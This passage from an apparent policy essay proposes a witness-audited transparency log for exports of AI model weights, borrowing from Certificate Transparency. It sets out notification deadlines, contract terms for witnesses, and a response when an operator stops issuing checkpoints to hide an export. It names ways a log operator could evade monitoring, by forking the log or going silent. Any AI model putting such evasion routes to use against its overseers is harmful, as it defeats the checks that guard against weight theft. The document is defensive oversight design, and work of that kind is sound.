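Chrome's engineers aim to respond to an incident within 24 hours. They check for faults in their own monitoring, may contact the log's operator, and discuss the incident in public (Acer 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). A day is too long when someone may be stealing weights, and a private log has no public mailing list, so each party needs assigned duties.

| Who must know | Who tells them | Deadline |
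|---|---|---|
| All witnesses and overseers | The finder's software, automatically | At once |
| Independent directors and trustees | The auditing firm, by telephone | One hour |
| The developer's security team | The auditing firm, once others hold copies | One hour |
| Regulators that aren't already overseers | The developer, with a copy from the auditing firm | One day, or sooner if the law requires it |
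| Customers and the public | The developer, or any witness if it fails to | Seven days |

The security team hears after the overseers because one of its members may have made the fork. It still needs to know within the hour, since an intruder may be active and only that team can cut off the intruder's access. If the auditing firm is under suspicion, another witness should take over its calls.

### What the contract should settle beforehand

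Certificate authorities have not always been as open as Venafi. O'Brien (2018), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, reported that the authority StartCom had failed to add certificates to its log and disclosed nothing. Some of the certificates appeared to have been logged again months later, which suggested a retroactive repair. According to *Upcoming CT Log Removal: WoSign*, Chrome dropped WoSign's log partly because the operator's reply gave too little detail about the failures and too few assurances that they would not recur. Chrome could punish vague answers by removing a log, but a witness has no such power unless its contract provides it.

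The contract between the developer and each witness should therefore include these terms:

- The witness may send any checkpoint, proof or failed request to the other overseers at once. It may publish them after seven days, or immediately if the developer publicly denies the conflict.
- The developer won't sue over an alarm raised in good faith, even if it proves false.
- The developer must supply a missing consistency proof within an hour, the disputed entries and their salts within a day, and a written timeline within two days.
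- The witness keeps every checkpoint it signs, as Mih recommends, and every validly signed one it refuses.
- The developer can't dismiss a witness or withhold its fee while an alarm is open.
- Test systems must have their own keys and log names.
- The developer pays for the investigation whatever it finds.
- The log can't restart until five witnesses and the auditing firm have accepted the written account.

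Developers will object most to the witness's right to publish. A published conflict could move a company's share price or alert a thief, and people who don't know how common accidental conflicts are may mistake one for a scandal. Seven days gives the developer time to find an innocent cause and publish it first. Venafi needed less than two days, so a longer delay would mainly help a developer with something to hide. The witness has only hashes and signatures to publish, so it can't reveal who accessed the weights.

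### When the checkpoints stop

An operator that wants to hide an export may stop issuing checkpoints instead of forking the log, because a stale view leaves no proof of misbehaviour. Exceeding the declared interval between checkpoints must therefore have consequences even without such proof.

If checkpoints are due every ten minutes, a witness's software should raise an alarm after 25 minutes without one. It should first check whether the other witnesses have newer checkpoints, because its own connection may have failed. If they do, it requests a consistency proof from the operator and catches up. If no witness has one, the overseers save the last checkpoint each of them holds, stop exports and telephone the developer. New jobs also stop unless the emergency group approves them.

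The developer can end the alarm by giving every witness the same checkpoint, one that extends everything they have signed. The log then needs no new identity, but the auditing firm should read every entry made during the gap and compare the entries with the key hardware's count of releases. If the silence lasts a day, the overseers should follow the full procedure for a fork, including a restart with a new key, and the developer should have to explain the gap in writing before exports resume.
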